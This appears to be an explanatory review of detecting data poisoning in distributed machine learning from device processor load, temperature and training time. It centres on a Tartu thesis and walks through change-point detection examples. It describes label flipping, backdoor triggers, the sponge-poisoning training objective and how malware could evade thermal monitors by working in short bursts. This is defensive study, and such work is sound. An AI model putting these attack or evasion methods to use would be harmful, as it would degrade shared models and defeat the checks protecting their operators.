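# Detecting data poisoning in distributed machine learning from device performance metrics, and the limits of doing so

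## Training across many devices, and how its data are poisoned

Distributed machine learning trains one model on several devices, each of which keeps its own data. Phones, hospital computers, cameras and drones can all take part. This suits data that are private or too large to move, but whoever runs the training cannot see the data. If a device holds mislabelled or damaged examples, whether by accident or because somebody put them there, the shared model learns from those too. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model becomes worse or misbehaves.

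Most defences look for poisoning in the models or updates that devices send. Another proposal is to monitor each device's processor load, temperature and training time. Kuchida (2025) tested this idea on ten Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, in *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu supervised by Mayowa Olapade and Huber Flores. Almost all the direct evidence for the idea comes from that thesis.

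### One round of training

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to turn one set of numbers into another. A training program runs labelled examples through the stack, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Those rates of change are the gradient. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

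In federated learning each device does all of this on a full copy of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. A round, meaning one cycle of local training and combination of the results, begins when the server picks some of the devices at random and sends them the current weights. Each device trains on its own examples, going over them one or more times, and returns the changed weights. The server then averages what it has received:

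w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples on that device, and n is the total across the devices taking part. If three devices hold 100, 100 and 200 photographs, their weights count for a quarter, a quarter and a half. Each device sends only its update and keeps its photographs. Kuchida gave ten devices equal shares of a picture collection, so each counted for a tenth, and had every device train on its share five times per round.

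Split learning instead divides the model between the device and a server. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest form. The device runs its examples through the first layers, up to the cut layer, and sends the resulting numbers (the activations) to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and works the gradient back to the cut layer. It returns only the gradient at that layer, which the device uses to adjust its own layers. The raw pictures stay on the device here too, but in this form the labels do not, because the server needs them to compute the loss. A U-shaped variant keeps the labels private by sending the server's output back to the device, which finishes the calculation.

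Federated learning gives a device monitor much more computation to observe than split learning does. Vepakomma and colleagues report that, with 100 devices training an image classifier, each device performed 29.4 teraflops of computation under federated learning and 0.1548 under split learning, about 190 times less. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found the two designs about equally useful on five health datasets, although split learning performed much worse in the Tartu experiments. Kuchida put three image-processing layers on the Raspberry Pis and three classification layers on a laptop, with a single pass over the data per round. The devices therefore worked in a short burst during each round of split learning, compared with a long one in each federated round.

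### What an attacker can change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on training by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, but the device may still follow the training procedure correctly. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update, regardless of the local data. This requires control of the device's software, or at least of the messages it sends, whereas data poisoning may require only access to the device's inputs.

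In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) show that an attacker can poison a device's training data without touching its software. They attacked a detector that uses an accelerometer to learn the normal vibration of a factory machine, in this case a cooling fan. While the detector was learning, they played sound at a frequency that falsified the accelerometer's readings, making them resemble the vibration of a faulty fan. The detector learned this vibration as a second normal pattern and later failed to detect the real fault. This detector was learning alone, but a device in a federated system takes in its data the same way. Kuchida gives the example of a drone with a smeared or blocked camera lens, which spoils training whether or not anyone intended it.

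Attacks also differ in their goals. Availability attacks lower the model's overall accuracy. Targeted attacks change its outputs on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks cause errors only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published backdoor attack, which NIST dates to 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choosing. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

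NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal an availability attack, because accuracy drops sharply. A server can measure this drop, but the drop alone does not identify the device that caused it. A per-device detector would provide that information. A backdoored model can do well on every ordinary test, so there may be no drop to detect.

NIST calls poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The few documented cases are the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and an attack on a malware-classification service. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them. Federated learning, by design, gives every participant a similar opportunity to poison the model.

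### The four corruptions in the Tartu experiments

Kuchida's main experiments used four methods to corrupt TrashNet, a collection of waste images in six classes such as glass, paper and metal.

- **Label flipping** gives a picture a wrong class, chosen at random. The picture itself does not change.
- **Blurring** applies a Gaussian blur with a radius of 2, as if the camera were out of focus.
- **Occlusion** covers between 2 and 33 percent of the picture with a nearly white rectangle.
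- **Steganography** hides a short text in the pixels. A computer commonly stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the hidden text replaces the lowest binary digit of some of them. No number changes by more than 1, which the eye cannot see.

Kuchida poisoned one, four, seven or all ten devices and varied the poisoning ratio, the share of a device's examples that is corrupted, from 5 to 30 percent in steps of five. Across the whole system, the corrupted share therefore ranged from one picture in 200 to three in ten. Kuchida corrupted the pictures before training began, so the readings cannot include the work of blurring or covering them.

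None of the four is a backdoor as described. NIST mentions attackers who use steganography to hide a trigger, but such an attack works by tying the trigger to a class, and Kuchida doesn't describe relabelling the pictures with hidden text. Without relabelling, hiding the text only changes some of the colour values, by at most one step in 255. This should affect training less than the other three do, which makes it a useful check on the results.

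### Why the server cannot simply look

The system is designed to prevent inspection of the data, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy for poisoning. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the problems a deployed system would have to address, but considered them beyond the scope of their work.

Many defences have the server inspect the updates instead, but updates can reveal the data used to compute them. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how researchers reconstructed private training images from a single gradient. One remedy is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to ensure that the server receives only the combined update. This protects honest participants' data, but it also hides any poisoned update from the server.

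Even a server that sees every update has to decide which differences are suspicious. Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example comes from the same source and none depends on another. If each device held a random sample of all the examples, the loss on any one device would on average equal the loss on the whole collection, and honest updates would look much alike. Real devices do not hold random samples. A camera beside a bottle bank, for example, sees mostly glass, so its honest update pulls the model towards answering "glass". The update from a device on which somebody had relabelled paper as glass might do the same.

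In their survey, Alhawas and Rassam say that one reason poisoned updates are hard to detect is that natural variation between devices can resemble manipulation. Devices may differ in the features they record, the mix of classes they see, how their data change over time, or how much data they hold. Monitoring the hardware does not fully avoid this problem, because a device with twice as many pictures will train for roughly twice as long. The problem did not arise in the main Tartu experiments because Kuchida split the pictures into equal random parts to keep the comparison clean, while noting that real deployments are usually different.

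### Reading the device, not the model

Kuchida argues that inspecting updates requires access to the model's internals, devices that train in sync, or a central server that everyone trusts, and that small devices on unreliable networks may offer none of these. Readings of processor load or temperature are already available, take few resources to collect, and require no knowledge of the model or the data. Kuchida proposes recording them during training and flagging a device whose readings depart from its own baseline, which is measured when it is idle or training on clean data.

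The usual device metrics are these:

- **Processor load:** the share of the processor's capacity in use.
- **Temperature:** the heat of the chip, from a built-in sensor. It follows the load with a delay and also depends on the room.
- **Memory use:** how much working memory is occupied.
- **Disk activity:** how much the device reads from and writes to storage.
- **Running time:** how long a stretch of training takes, such as one round.

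Kuchida cites precedents from other branches of security. Detectors for flooding attacks on drone networks used processor load, temperature and packet rates, and reached over 99 percent accuracy. The Andromaly system looks for malware on Android phones using signs such as processor load and battery drain. These attacks are only loosely analogous to data poisoning, because malware is an extra program and a flood is extra traffic, so both give the device more work. A device with poisoned data runs the same training program as before, on different numbers.

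Kuchida's proposal also assumes that the attacker controls only the local data and cannot alter the training software or tamper with the readings.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

This kind of detector classifies each device as poisoned or clean, so it can wrongly flag a clean device or miss a poisoned one. In the invented example below, ten of 100 devices are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
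|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all devices that are poisoned (here 10 of 100, or 10 percent). The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned devices that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of clean devices that it flags (9 of 90, or 10 percent). Precision is the share of flagged devices that are poisoned (8 of 17, or 47 percent). Accuracy is the share of all devices that the detector labels correctly (8 poisoned and 81 clean of 100, or 89 percent).

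People quote accuracy most readily, but it can mislead. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90 percent on these devices, one point more than the detector in this example, without detecting any poisoning. An operator deciding whether to expel a flagged device needs to know the precision, and in this example more than half of the expelled devices would have been wrongly flagged.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose 70 of the 100 devices were poisoned, the same proportion as in Kuchida's runs with seven bad devices out of ten. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the detector would flag 56 poisoned devices and 3 clean ones, and its precision would rise from 47 to 95 percent.

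## Why poisoned data might change how a device runs

A device does almost exactly the same work on a mislabelled picture as on a correctly labelled one, which is the main difficulty for a detector that relies on processor load, temperature or running time. The network's design determines how many multiplications and additions each picture needs, and the training program sets the number of pictures in a batch. Corrupting a picture changes the numbers that the device multiplies, but not how many multiplications it performs.

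Kuchida trained a network with about 2 million weights to sort waste, and estimates that it takes 200 million operations, presumably to pass one picture through the layers once. Working back through the layers to compute the gradient usually takes about twice as many, so training on one picture takes roughly 600 million operations. A batch of 32 pictures, a common size, would take about 19 billion.

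Suppose somebody has given eight of those 32 pictures the wrong label. The device runs all 32 through the network exactly as before, because the labels play no part until the network has produced its six probabilities, one for each class of waste. With the usual loss for classification (cross-entropy), the program then subtracts 1 from the probability of the labelled class and 0 from each of the others. The results are the starting point for the gradient. In this invented example, the picture shows a glass bottle:

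| | Glass | Paper | Each of the other four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Starting gradient, labelled "glass" | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Starting gradient, labelled "paper" | 0.70 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

The wrong label pushes the weights in a different direction and by a larger amount, which can ruin the model over many pictures. But with either label, the device does six subtractions and sends six numbers back through the same layers, and it multiplies by −0.90 as quickly as by 0.10. Altering the pictures doesn't change the number of calculations either, since a blurred or half-covered photograph has as many pixels as the original.

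Measurements of ordinary training fit this account. *Learn More by Using Less* (2024), a paper on federated learning with battery-powered devices, reports that the energy a given device used per round on a given dataset was "largely invariant" in its experiments.

The time a device spends on training is roughly

training time = E × B × (t_load + t_step)

where E is the number of passes over the data (epochs), B is the number of batches in each pass, t_load is the time needed to fetch and prepare a batch, and t_step is the time needed for the arithmetic. Poisoning that replaces pictures rather than adding them leaves B unchanged, and t_step should barely move. That leaves the number of epochs and the loading time. Poisoning might also change how much power the processor draws during a step, or it might involve extra software that runs alongside the training.

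### The length of training

Many training programs continue until the model stops improving, so data that are harder to learn from could change the number of epochs. Kuchida looked for such an effect in a feasibility study on a single Raspberry Pi 4, before the experiments with ten devices. Kuchida hypothesized that poisoned data would make the gradients noisier, slow learning and raise the device's temperature.

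The Pi trained on a Chinese collection of traffic-sign pictures. Kuchida either flipped labels or covered a random part of the picture with a black patch, at poisoning ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. A phone with a built-in thermal camera recorded the board's surface temperature, while the Pi logged its own processor load and training time. Kuchida compared these runs with runs on clean data under the same environmental conditions.

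Temperature and training time both rose with the poisoning ratio. With 20 percent of the pictures occluded, the Pi was on average 5.3°C warmer than on clean data. Training took 18 to 22 percent longer, depending on the type of poisoning. Kuchida concluded that poisoning alters convergence and leaves a detectable signature in the device. The thesis's abstract also mentions higher processor load, but this study's results include no figure for it.

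These large differences are hard to interpret because Kuchida does not report which model the Pi trained, what ended the training, or how many times each condition ran. If the program ran for a fixed number of epochs, each epoch must have taken longer, which noisier gradients cannot explain. If it ran until the model stopped improving, poisoning may have added epochs, for example by extending a run from 50 to about 60.

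Extra epochs would account for the longer training, but probably not for all of the extra heat. A chip under a steady load warms quickly at first and levels off once it loses heat as fast as it produces it. If it eventually settles R degrees above its starting temperature, its average rise over a run of length L is

average rise = R × [1 − (τ/L) × (1 − e^(−L/τ))]

where τ is the time the chip takes to complete about 63 percent of its warming. A longer run has a higher average because the warming-up period makes up a smaller share of it. However, whatever the value of τ, making the run 22 percent longer adds at most about 6 percent of R. For a chip that warms by 50°C, that is 3°C. If the run lasts 20 times as long as τ, the difference is less than half a degree. On this simple model, something else must have contributed to the 5.3°C, such as a higher power draw or a warmer start.

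The board may have already been warmer when the poisoned runs began. If the clean run came first and the poisoned runs followed in order of severity, without enough time to cool between them, the temperature would climb from run to run whatever the data contained. Heat can also lengthen training, because a Raspberry Pi 4 slows its processor when the chip reaches about 80°C. Kuchida does not give the order of the runs or the cooling time between them. Repeating each condition several times in random order would show whether the poisoning was responsible.

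In the later experiments with ten devices, poisoning shortened training instead. On clean data, training typically converged within 40 rounds. When all ten devices held 30 percent poisoned data, federated training stopped around round 7. The program ended training after five rounds without improvement, so the last improvement must have come at about round 2. With five epochs per round, each device completed about 35 epochs, compared with up to 200 on clean data. Split learning, which was set to end after ten rounds without improvement, stopped after at most 20 rounds under heavy poisoning.

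The two results need not contradict each other, because the direction of the effect depends on the rule for ending training:

| Training ends when | Likely effect of poisoned data on training time |
|---|---|
| The device has completed a fixed number of epochs | None |
| The model reaches a target accuracy | Longer, possibly without end |
| Several rounds pass without improvement | Shorter if the model stalls early, longer if it keeps improving slowly |

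The most heavily poisoned federated runs were unusually short, so an operator who looked only for unusually long training would have missed them. Checking for unusually short runs as well would have caught them, but only if the operator already knew how long clean training takes with that model and data.

The length of training also could not identify the poisoned device in these experiments. The whole system stopped together, so a poisoned device completed the same number of rounds as a clean one. Every device also ran the same fixed number of epochs in each round, however well the model was learning, so slower learning could not make a poisoned device train for longer than the others. It could in a system where each device decides when to end its local training, and a monitor might then see a useful difference between devices.

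### The cost of loading pictures

The device needs the pictures in memory as plain numbers before each training step. The time needed to read them from storage and decompress them depends on the files. Corrupting a picture can change its file considerably, even though the network's arithmetic stays the same.

Common picture formats need fewer bytes for smooth areas than for fine detail. Blurring removes detail and a plain rectangle has none, so both should make a file smaller and slightly quicker to load. Hidden text is likely to have the opposite effect. JPEG saves space by discarding small differences in colour, which would destroy a message stored in the lowest binary digits. The message survives only in a lossless format such as PNG, in which a photograph typically takes several times as many bytes. If the clean pictures were JPEGs and the ones with hidden text were PNGs, the poisoned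 devices would have had to read more data and run a different decompression routine. Label flipping does not change the picture files.

Comparing flipped labels with hidden text can help distinguish two explanations for a trace in a device's performance metrics. If the trace comes from disrupted learning, flipped labels should leave a clear one, because they reduced the federated model's accuracy more than any other corruption did when all ten devices were poisoned at 30 percent. If the trace comes from the files, flipped labels should leave none, and hidden text could leave the strongest even though it barely changes the picture.

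Kuchida reports that label flipping changed the device readings less than blurring and steganography did, in tests with other programs running in the background. Kuchida's explanation is that flipping a label probably disturbs the direction of the gradient less than altering the pixels does. This is doubtful, because a wrong label can reverse part of the gradient, as it did for the glass bottle, and the direction of a gradient does not affect how long a processor takes to compute it. Differences between the files would explain the smaller change more simply.

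Kuchida altered the pictures before training began but does not give the format in which the devices stored them, so it is unknown whether the files differed. Kuchida also does not say whether the program decoded each picture only once or in every epoch. If it decoded them once and kept the results in memory, any difference would have been confined to the start of the run.

An easy check would be to save the clean pictures with the same program and in the same format as the poisoned ones, because saving a picture again can change its file size even if nobody edits it. If the difference in the readings then disappeared, the detector would have been recognising processed files. Such a detector would be of little use against a dirty camera lens, because the camera would still save its pictures in the usual format.

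### Power that depends on the numbers

A processor uses energy when its transistors switch between 0 and 1. The energy needed for a multiplication therefore depends a little on the numbers involved, even when the time it takes does not. Some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, which makes their energy use depend much more on the numbers. Neural networks produce many zeros because a common step between layers, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

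*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which, on average, 44 percent of a network's operations involved a zero and contributed nothing to the answer. A chip designed to skip them used half as much energy and processed 1.37 times as many inputs in the same time. An attacker can remove this saving by making the network produce fewer zeros.

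Attackers first increased models' energy use and delay with "sponge examples", inputs crafted to make a trained model work as hard as possible. According to the review of earlier attacks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased the energy use and delay of language models about thirtyfold. One raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. However, the attacker has to craft each input separately and keep submitting them.

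Cinà and colleagues moved the attack into training, so that the finished model wastes energy on every input it receives. They call this sponge poisoning. The attacker trains the model to minimise

Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

The first sum adds up the ordinary loss L over all the training examples, where x is a picture, y is its label and w is the model's weights. The second sum covers only the examples the attacker controls. E estimates how many outputs inside the network differ from zero, and λ sets how much wasting energy counts relative to keeping the model accurate. For each output φ, the attacker adds φ² / (φ² + σ) to E, where σ is a very small number. If σ is 0.0001, an output of 0 adds nothing, an output of 0.1 adds 0.99, and an output of 5 adds almost exactly 1. The attacker therefore gains nearly as much from a tiny output as from a large one, so training can fill the network with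 small non-zero values while the model still classifies correctly.

Cinà and colleagues report that the attack can almost completely cancel the benefit of the specialised chips, and that the share of examples the attacker controls makes little difference. The extra energy use comes when people use the finished model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) found the same on phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. They trained two compact networks designed for mobile devices, and the finished models used significantly more energy when the phones ran them. Newer phone processors appeared to be more vulnerable because they gain more from skipping zeros. Wang and colleagues mention one that does about three times as much arithmetic per watt when three quarters of a network's weights are zero. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), which covers models that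 interpret sensor data, also reports that the higher energy use and delay occur in deployment. As a side effect, training would also take slightly more computation, since the device has to compute E and its gradient.

Sponge poisoning shows that an attacker can change a model's power consumption through training, but it is weak evidence that flipped labels or blurred pictures can be detected this way. The attacker pushes the network's outputs away from zero by changing the training rule, which requires control of the software. Ordinary poisoned data does not have the same systematic effect. The Raspberry Pi's general-purpose processor also does not skip multiplications by zero when it runs standard training software.

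In federated learning, if one participant makes the shared model wasteful, it becomes wasteful on every device. An operator monitoring the devices might notice that the model was using more power, but could not tell from this whose update was responsible.

This mechanism also does not readily explain why the Raspberry Pi ran warmer in the feasibility study. Computers usually store black as zero, so black patches should, if anything, reduce switching in the first layer, unless the program rescales the pixel values before training.

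### Attacks that run their own software

The best evidence that device readings can reveal an attack comes from cases where the attacker runs extra code. In *ThermWare*, Garg, Shahid and colleagues (2023) pointed thermal cameras at a BeagleBone Black, a single-board computer much like a Raspberry Pi. Different chips on the board heat up during different tasks, and the storage chip warms only when the device writes a file. Malware often writes files, so the researchers first tried to detect file writes.

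They wrote files of between 25 and 1,000 kilobytes, 20 times at each size. A $10,000 camera detected writes of 500 kilobytes or more with at least 90 percent accuracy. A $500 camera reached around 70 percent for files above 300 kilobytes. For smaller files, the cheaper camera was more accurate than the expensive one, but still only 30 to 50 percent accurate.

Garg and colleagues then had the board imitate a thermostat, an air-quality sensor and a voice assistant while malicious routines (ransomware, cryptocurrency mining, password guessing and network scanning) ran alongside the normal task. Their results add up to 267 detections in 280 runs, with seven false alerts. Most of the false alerts came while the processor was still cooling down after ransomware or mining. Eleven of the 13 misses occurred while the voice assistant was playing music, a demanding task that the detector had learned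 to accept as normal. During music playback, the detector missed eight of ten network scans, which need little processing. The researchers add that malware could evade the detector by working in short bursts and letting the chips cool in between.

In this work, Garg and colleagues studied file writes and malware, and did not discuss data poisoning or attacks on model training. Kuchida nevertheless cites it, under the name "ThermAware", as a demonstration that data poisoning during training can cause abnormal heat patterns. The feasibility study therefore lacks the precedent Kuchida claims for it.

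Research on radio sensors comes closer to data poisoning because the attacks falsify data. ElectroSense is a network of volunteers' sensors, many of them Raspberry Pis with radio receivers, that measure how heavily each part of the radio spectrum is used. An attacker might falsify the measurements to make a free band look busy or to hide an illegal transmission. In *CyberSpec*, Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022) tried to detect seven such attacks on nine Raspberry Pis by monitoring how the devices ran.

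Their monitor counted operating system events in 50-second windows, the time a sensor needs to scan the whole spectrum. These events included memory and file operations, processor activity, network traffic and requests for random numbers. The researchers recorded eight days of normal behaviour on each device, then ran every attack for two hours at each of six sizes, from a very narrow slice of the spectrum to a wide one. The table gives results for a single detector covering all nine devices, with ranges showing how detection varied with attack size.

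| Attack | What the attacker's software does | Attack windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic | Replaces one band's measurements with another's, making a new copy in every scan | 100% |
| Confusion | Swaps the measurements of two bands in every scan | 100% |
| Delay | Stores new measurements and reports old ones | 100% |
| Spoof | Copies measurements and adds random noise | 99–100% |
| Noise | Adds random noise to the measurements | 61–100% |
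| Repeat | Copies one band's measurements once and keeps reporting them for other bands | 6–29% |
| Freeze | Saves the measurements once and keeps reporting them | 7–32% |

The mimic and repeat attacks falsify data in nearly the same way: both report one band's measurements as another's. But mimic writes to a file in every scan, while repeat writes once and afterwards only reads. The detector caught mimic every time but missed repeat most of the time, which Huertas Celdrán and colleagues attribute to their monitor not recording file reads. The detector picked up the work the attack software did, so it mostly missed equally false data that took less work to produce.

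Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, using four Raspberry Pis, 75 kinds of event and eight attacks. This time the devices trained the detector together through federated learning. It caught six of the attacks in every test window on all four devices, but flagged only 3 to 6 percent of the windows with repeat and 0 to 4 percent of those with freeze. It accepted 96 to 100 percent of normal windows. The researchers carried out the attacks by modifying and recompiling the sensor's program, and some of the changes were easy to see in the readings. For example, the attacks that add noise requested random numbers far more often than the normal program did.

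An attacker who installs software to blur or relabel each picture as it arrives would give a monitor similar evidence. If the software made its changes once, before the monitor started, as in Kuchida's experiments, there might be little left to detect. Data can also be corrupted without any software on the device, for example by smearing a camera's lens or by using sound to falsify an accelerometer's readings, as Ino and colleagues did.

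## From device readings to a suspicion score

Kuchida's detector counts how often a device's readings shift abruptly during training. It compares that count with the device's idle and clean baselines to produce a score called the Device Change Point Index (DCPI). A simple rule or a trained classifier is then applied to the score to classify the device as holding poisoned data or not.

### Recording the readings

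During training, a monitoring program called Telegraf reads each device's processor load, memory use, disk activity and temperature at regular intervals. InfluxDB, a time-series database, stores the readings. To avoid changes in the readings from other causes, Kuchida measured the devices while training had priority on them and kept the room at about 23°C.

Kuchida then trimmed each record to the device's own training phase, leaving out the time the server spent combining updates. Without this step, the processor load would drop at the end of each round and jump at the start of the next, and the detector would count those shifts regardless of what the data contained. A device that waited longer for the others would also have a longer record, which would change its score.

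The thesis does not specify whether the detector analyses each metric separately or all of them together. A joint analysis with Kuchida's cost function would add up the squared changes in all the metrics, so the metric with the numerically largest changes would dominate. A temperature rise of 5 degrees would count as much as an extra 5 megabytes of memory. If the program recorded memory in bytes, the temperature would hardly count at all. The usual remedy is to divide each metric by its typical variation first, but Kuchida does not mention doing so.

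### Finding the change points

A change point is a moment at which the statistical behaviour of a series shifts. An algorithm can look for change points by trying different ways to divide the series into segments and measuring how uniform each segment is. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes the cost function and penalty this requires. The cost function gives a segment a higher value the more its readings differ from one another. The penalty, added for every change point, stops the algorithm from cutting the series into tiny segments, which would otherwise always fit best.

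Kuchida used an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It finds the segmentation with the lowest value of

total cost = Σ C(segment) + β × (number of change points)

where C is the cost function and β is the penalty. Kuchida's cost function is the squared error. For each segment, the algorithm takes the average of the readings, squares each reading's distance from that average, and adds up the squares.

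Suppose that six readings of processor load, in percent, are 70, 71, 69, 90, 91 and 89, and that the penalty is 50. As one segment, the readings average 80, and their squared differences from that average add up to 100 + 81 + 121 + 100 + 121 + 81 = 604. If the algorithm cuts the series after the third reading, the halves average 70 and 90, and the squared differences in each half add up to 2. With the penalty, the total is 2 + 2 + 50 = 54. Since 54 is less than 604, the algorithm marks a change point there.

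Checking every possible segmentation would soon become impractical. Each gap between readings either contains a change point or doesn't, so six readings allow 32 segmentations and 100 readings allow more than 10²⁹. PELT avoids this by working through the series one reading at a time and reusing earlier results. Let F(s) be the lowest total cost for the first s readings. If the last change point comes after reading t, the best arrangement of everything before it is already known, so

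F(s) = the minimum, over all t < s, of F(t) + C(readings t+1 to s) + β

The calculation starts from F(0) = −β, which cancels the penalty for the first segment because no change point precedes it. In the example, the algorithm has the following options when it reaches the fourth reading, the first one after the jump:

| Last change point | F(t) | Cost of the readings since then | Total, including the penalty of 50 |
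|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | 302 | 302 |
| After reading 1 | 0 | 268.7 | 318.7 |
| After reading 2 | 0.5 | 220.5 | 271 |
| After reading 3 | 2 | 0 | 52 |

The lowest total is 52, so F(4) = 52, with a change point after the third reading. Two more steps give F(5) = 52.5 and F(6) = 54, the same answer as before.

This procedure (optimal partitioning) is older than PELT. Its running time grows with the square of the number of readings, because every new reading requires a comparison with all the earlier positions. Killick and colleagues added a rule for discarding positions. With the squared-error cost, the algorithm can drop position t as soon as

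F(t) + C(readings t+1 to s) ≥ F(s)

In the example, the left-hand side at the fourth reading is 252 for no change point, 268.7 for one after the first reading and 221 for one after the second. All three exceed 52, so the algorithm never has to consider those positions again. Whatever the later readings are, putting the last change point after the fourth reading will be at least as good as putting it at any of those positions. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) confirms that an algorithm can permanently remove a position once the condition holds at a single step.

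Discarding positions saves time without changing the answer. Killick and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected running time grows in proportion to the length of the record. The most important condition is that longer records contain proportionally more change points. The algorithm can discard fewer positions in a long, steady record, and in the worst case it is no faster than the older method.

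PELT is what Truong and colleagues call an offline method, meaning it analyses readings after they have all been collected. Kuchida's published algorithm scores a device after it finishes training for the round, although the abstract describes the detection as real-time. The score still comes early enough to act on before the server averages the updates.

### Shifts in level and shifts in variation

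Kuchida writes that the squared-error cost, which the thesis calls costL2, detects shifts in both the mean and the variance of the readings. Ruptures, the Python library that accompanies the review by Truong and colleagues, has a function of the same name. Its documentation page, *Least squared deviation (CostL2)*, describes it as detecting shifts in the mean.

In the invented series 79, 81, 79, 81, 70, 90, 70, 90, both halves average 80, but deviations from that average are ten times as large in the second half. Treated as one segment, the series has a total squared error of 404. Splitting it in the middle gives errors of 4 and 400, which also add up to 404, so comparing the totals does not reveal the change from steady to erratic readings.

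However, greater variation can still increase the number of change points. With a penalty of 50, and if a segment can consist of a single reading, the algorithm keeps the first four readings together and treats each of the last four as a new level. This produces four change points and gives the lowest penalized total, 4 + 4 × 50 = 204. With a penalty of 200, it would find no change points. Kuchida's detector may therefore respond when readings become more erratic, but only if the swings are large enough to outweigh the penalty.

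A different cost function would detect the change in variation directly. *Gaussian process change (CostNormal)*, from ruptures, describes one that multiplies a segment's length by the logarithm of its variance. For the same eight readings, the cost of a single segment is about 31.4, and splitting the series in the middle reduces the total to 18.4. Killick and colleagues used a similar function when they tested PELT on changes in variance.

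The squared-error cost also handles gradual changes poorly, which matters for temperature. Suppose a chip warms by 1°C between readings for 20 readings in a row. With a penalty of 50, the best segmentation has two change points, because the algorithm approximates the slope with three steps. A device that starts training cool will therefore have more change points than one that is already warm, even if its temperature never changes abruptly.

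### How the settings affect the count

The number of change points depends heavily on the penalty. For the six readings of processor load, the results range from none to five:

| Penalty | Best segmentation | Change points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70, 71, 69, 90, 91, 89 | 0 |
| 50 | 70, 71, 69 / 90, 91, 89 | 1 |
| 1 | 70, 71 / 69 / 90, 91 / 89 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 70 / 71 / 69 / 90 / 91 / 89 | 5 |

Truong and colleagues warn that too small a penalty produces change points that are only noise, while too large a penalty leaves only the biggest shifts, or none. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, sets the penalty to β = p × log n, where n is the number of readings and p is the number of quantities each change point adds. This formula assumes a cost based on probabilities, so for the squared error the penalty must also be multiplied by the variance of the noise. With 300 readings and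 p = 2 (the position of the change and the new average), the penalty should be about 11 if the readings typically vary by 1 unit, and about 46 if they vary by 2. The same penalty is therefore unlikely to suit both processor load and temperature.

Kuchida does not report the penalty or the interval between readings. The ruptures library's reference page for its version of the algorithm, *Pelt*, lists no default penalty, so users have to choose one. Without knowing the penalty Kuchida used, another researcher could not reproduce the scores even from the original readings. It would also be useful to know whether poisoned devices still have more change points than clean ones at other penalties. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes one efficient way to try many of them.

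Kuchida does report two other settings, a "window size" of 2 and a "skip" of 5 for federated learning, and 1 for both in split learning. The federated values match the defaults in ruptures for the minimum segment length (2) and the spacing between candidate change points (5). As ruptures' *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)* explains, a spacing of 5 allows change points only after readings 5, 10, 15 and so on.

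If Kuchida meant these settings, the federated detector would miss the jump in the six-reading example. The only position it could consider is after the fifth reading, but that would leave a final segment of one reading, and the minimum is two. In a longer record, the algorithm would usually place the change point at a nearby position, but it could miss a brief spike. It could also find at most one change point per five readings, whereas the split-learning detector could find one after almost every reading. The counts from the two kinds of training are therefore not directly comparable, although Kuchida analyses them separately.

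A minimum length above one also complicates discarding positions. The *PELT* implementation in another library, skchange, delays discarding in such cases so that it still finds the best segmentation.

### From a count to a score

Kuchida divides the number of change points by the length of the observation, T, to obtain the Change Point Index:

CPI = (number of change points) / T

If T is measured in readings, 15 change points in 300 readings give a CPI of 0.05. In a short record, the CPI can take only a few values. With 20 readings, one change point gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so one extra change point can determine whether a device looks suspicious.

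Dividing by T makes long and short records comparable if change points occur at a steady rate. But some change points may occur once per round, such as when the program finishes loading pictures and begins the arithmetic. A round with three such change points in 60 readings has a CPI of 0.05. If poisoned data made the round 20 percent longer without adding change points, the CPI would fall to about 0.042. Training took about that much longer in Kuchida's feasibility study, so this effect could make poisoning harder to detect.

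The next step uses the two baselines. Kuchida measured the idle CPI over an hour in which the devices were switched on but not training, and the clean CPI over ten rounds of training on clean data. The threshold and the score are

threshold = |CPI_idle − CPI_clean|

DCPI = |CPI_observed − threshold|

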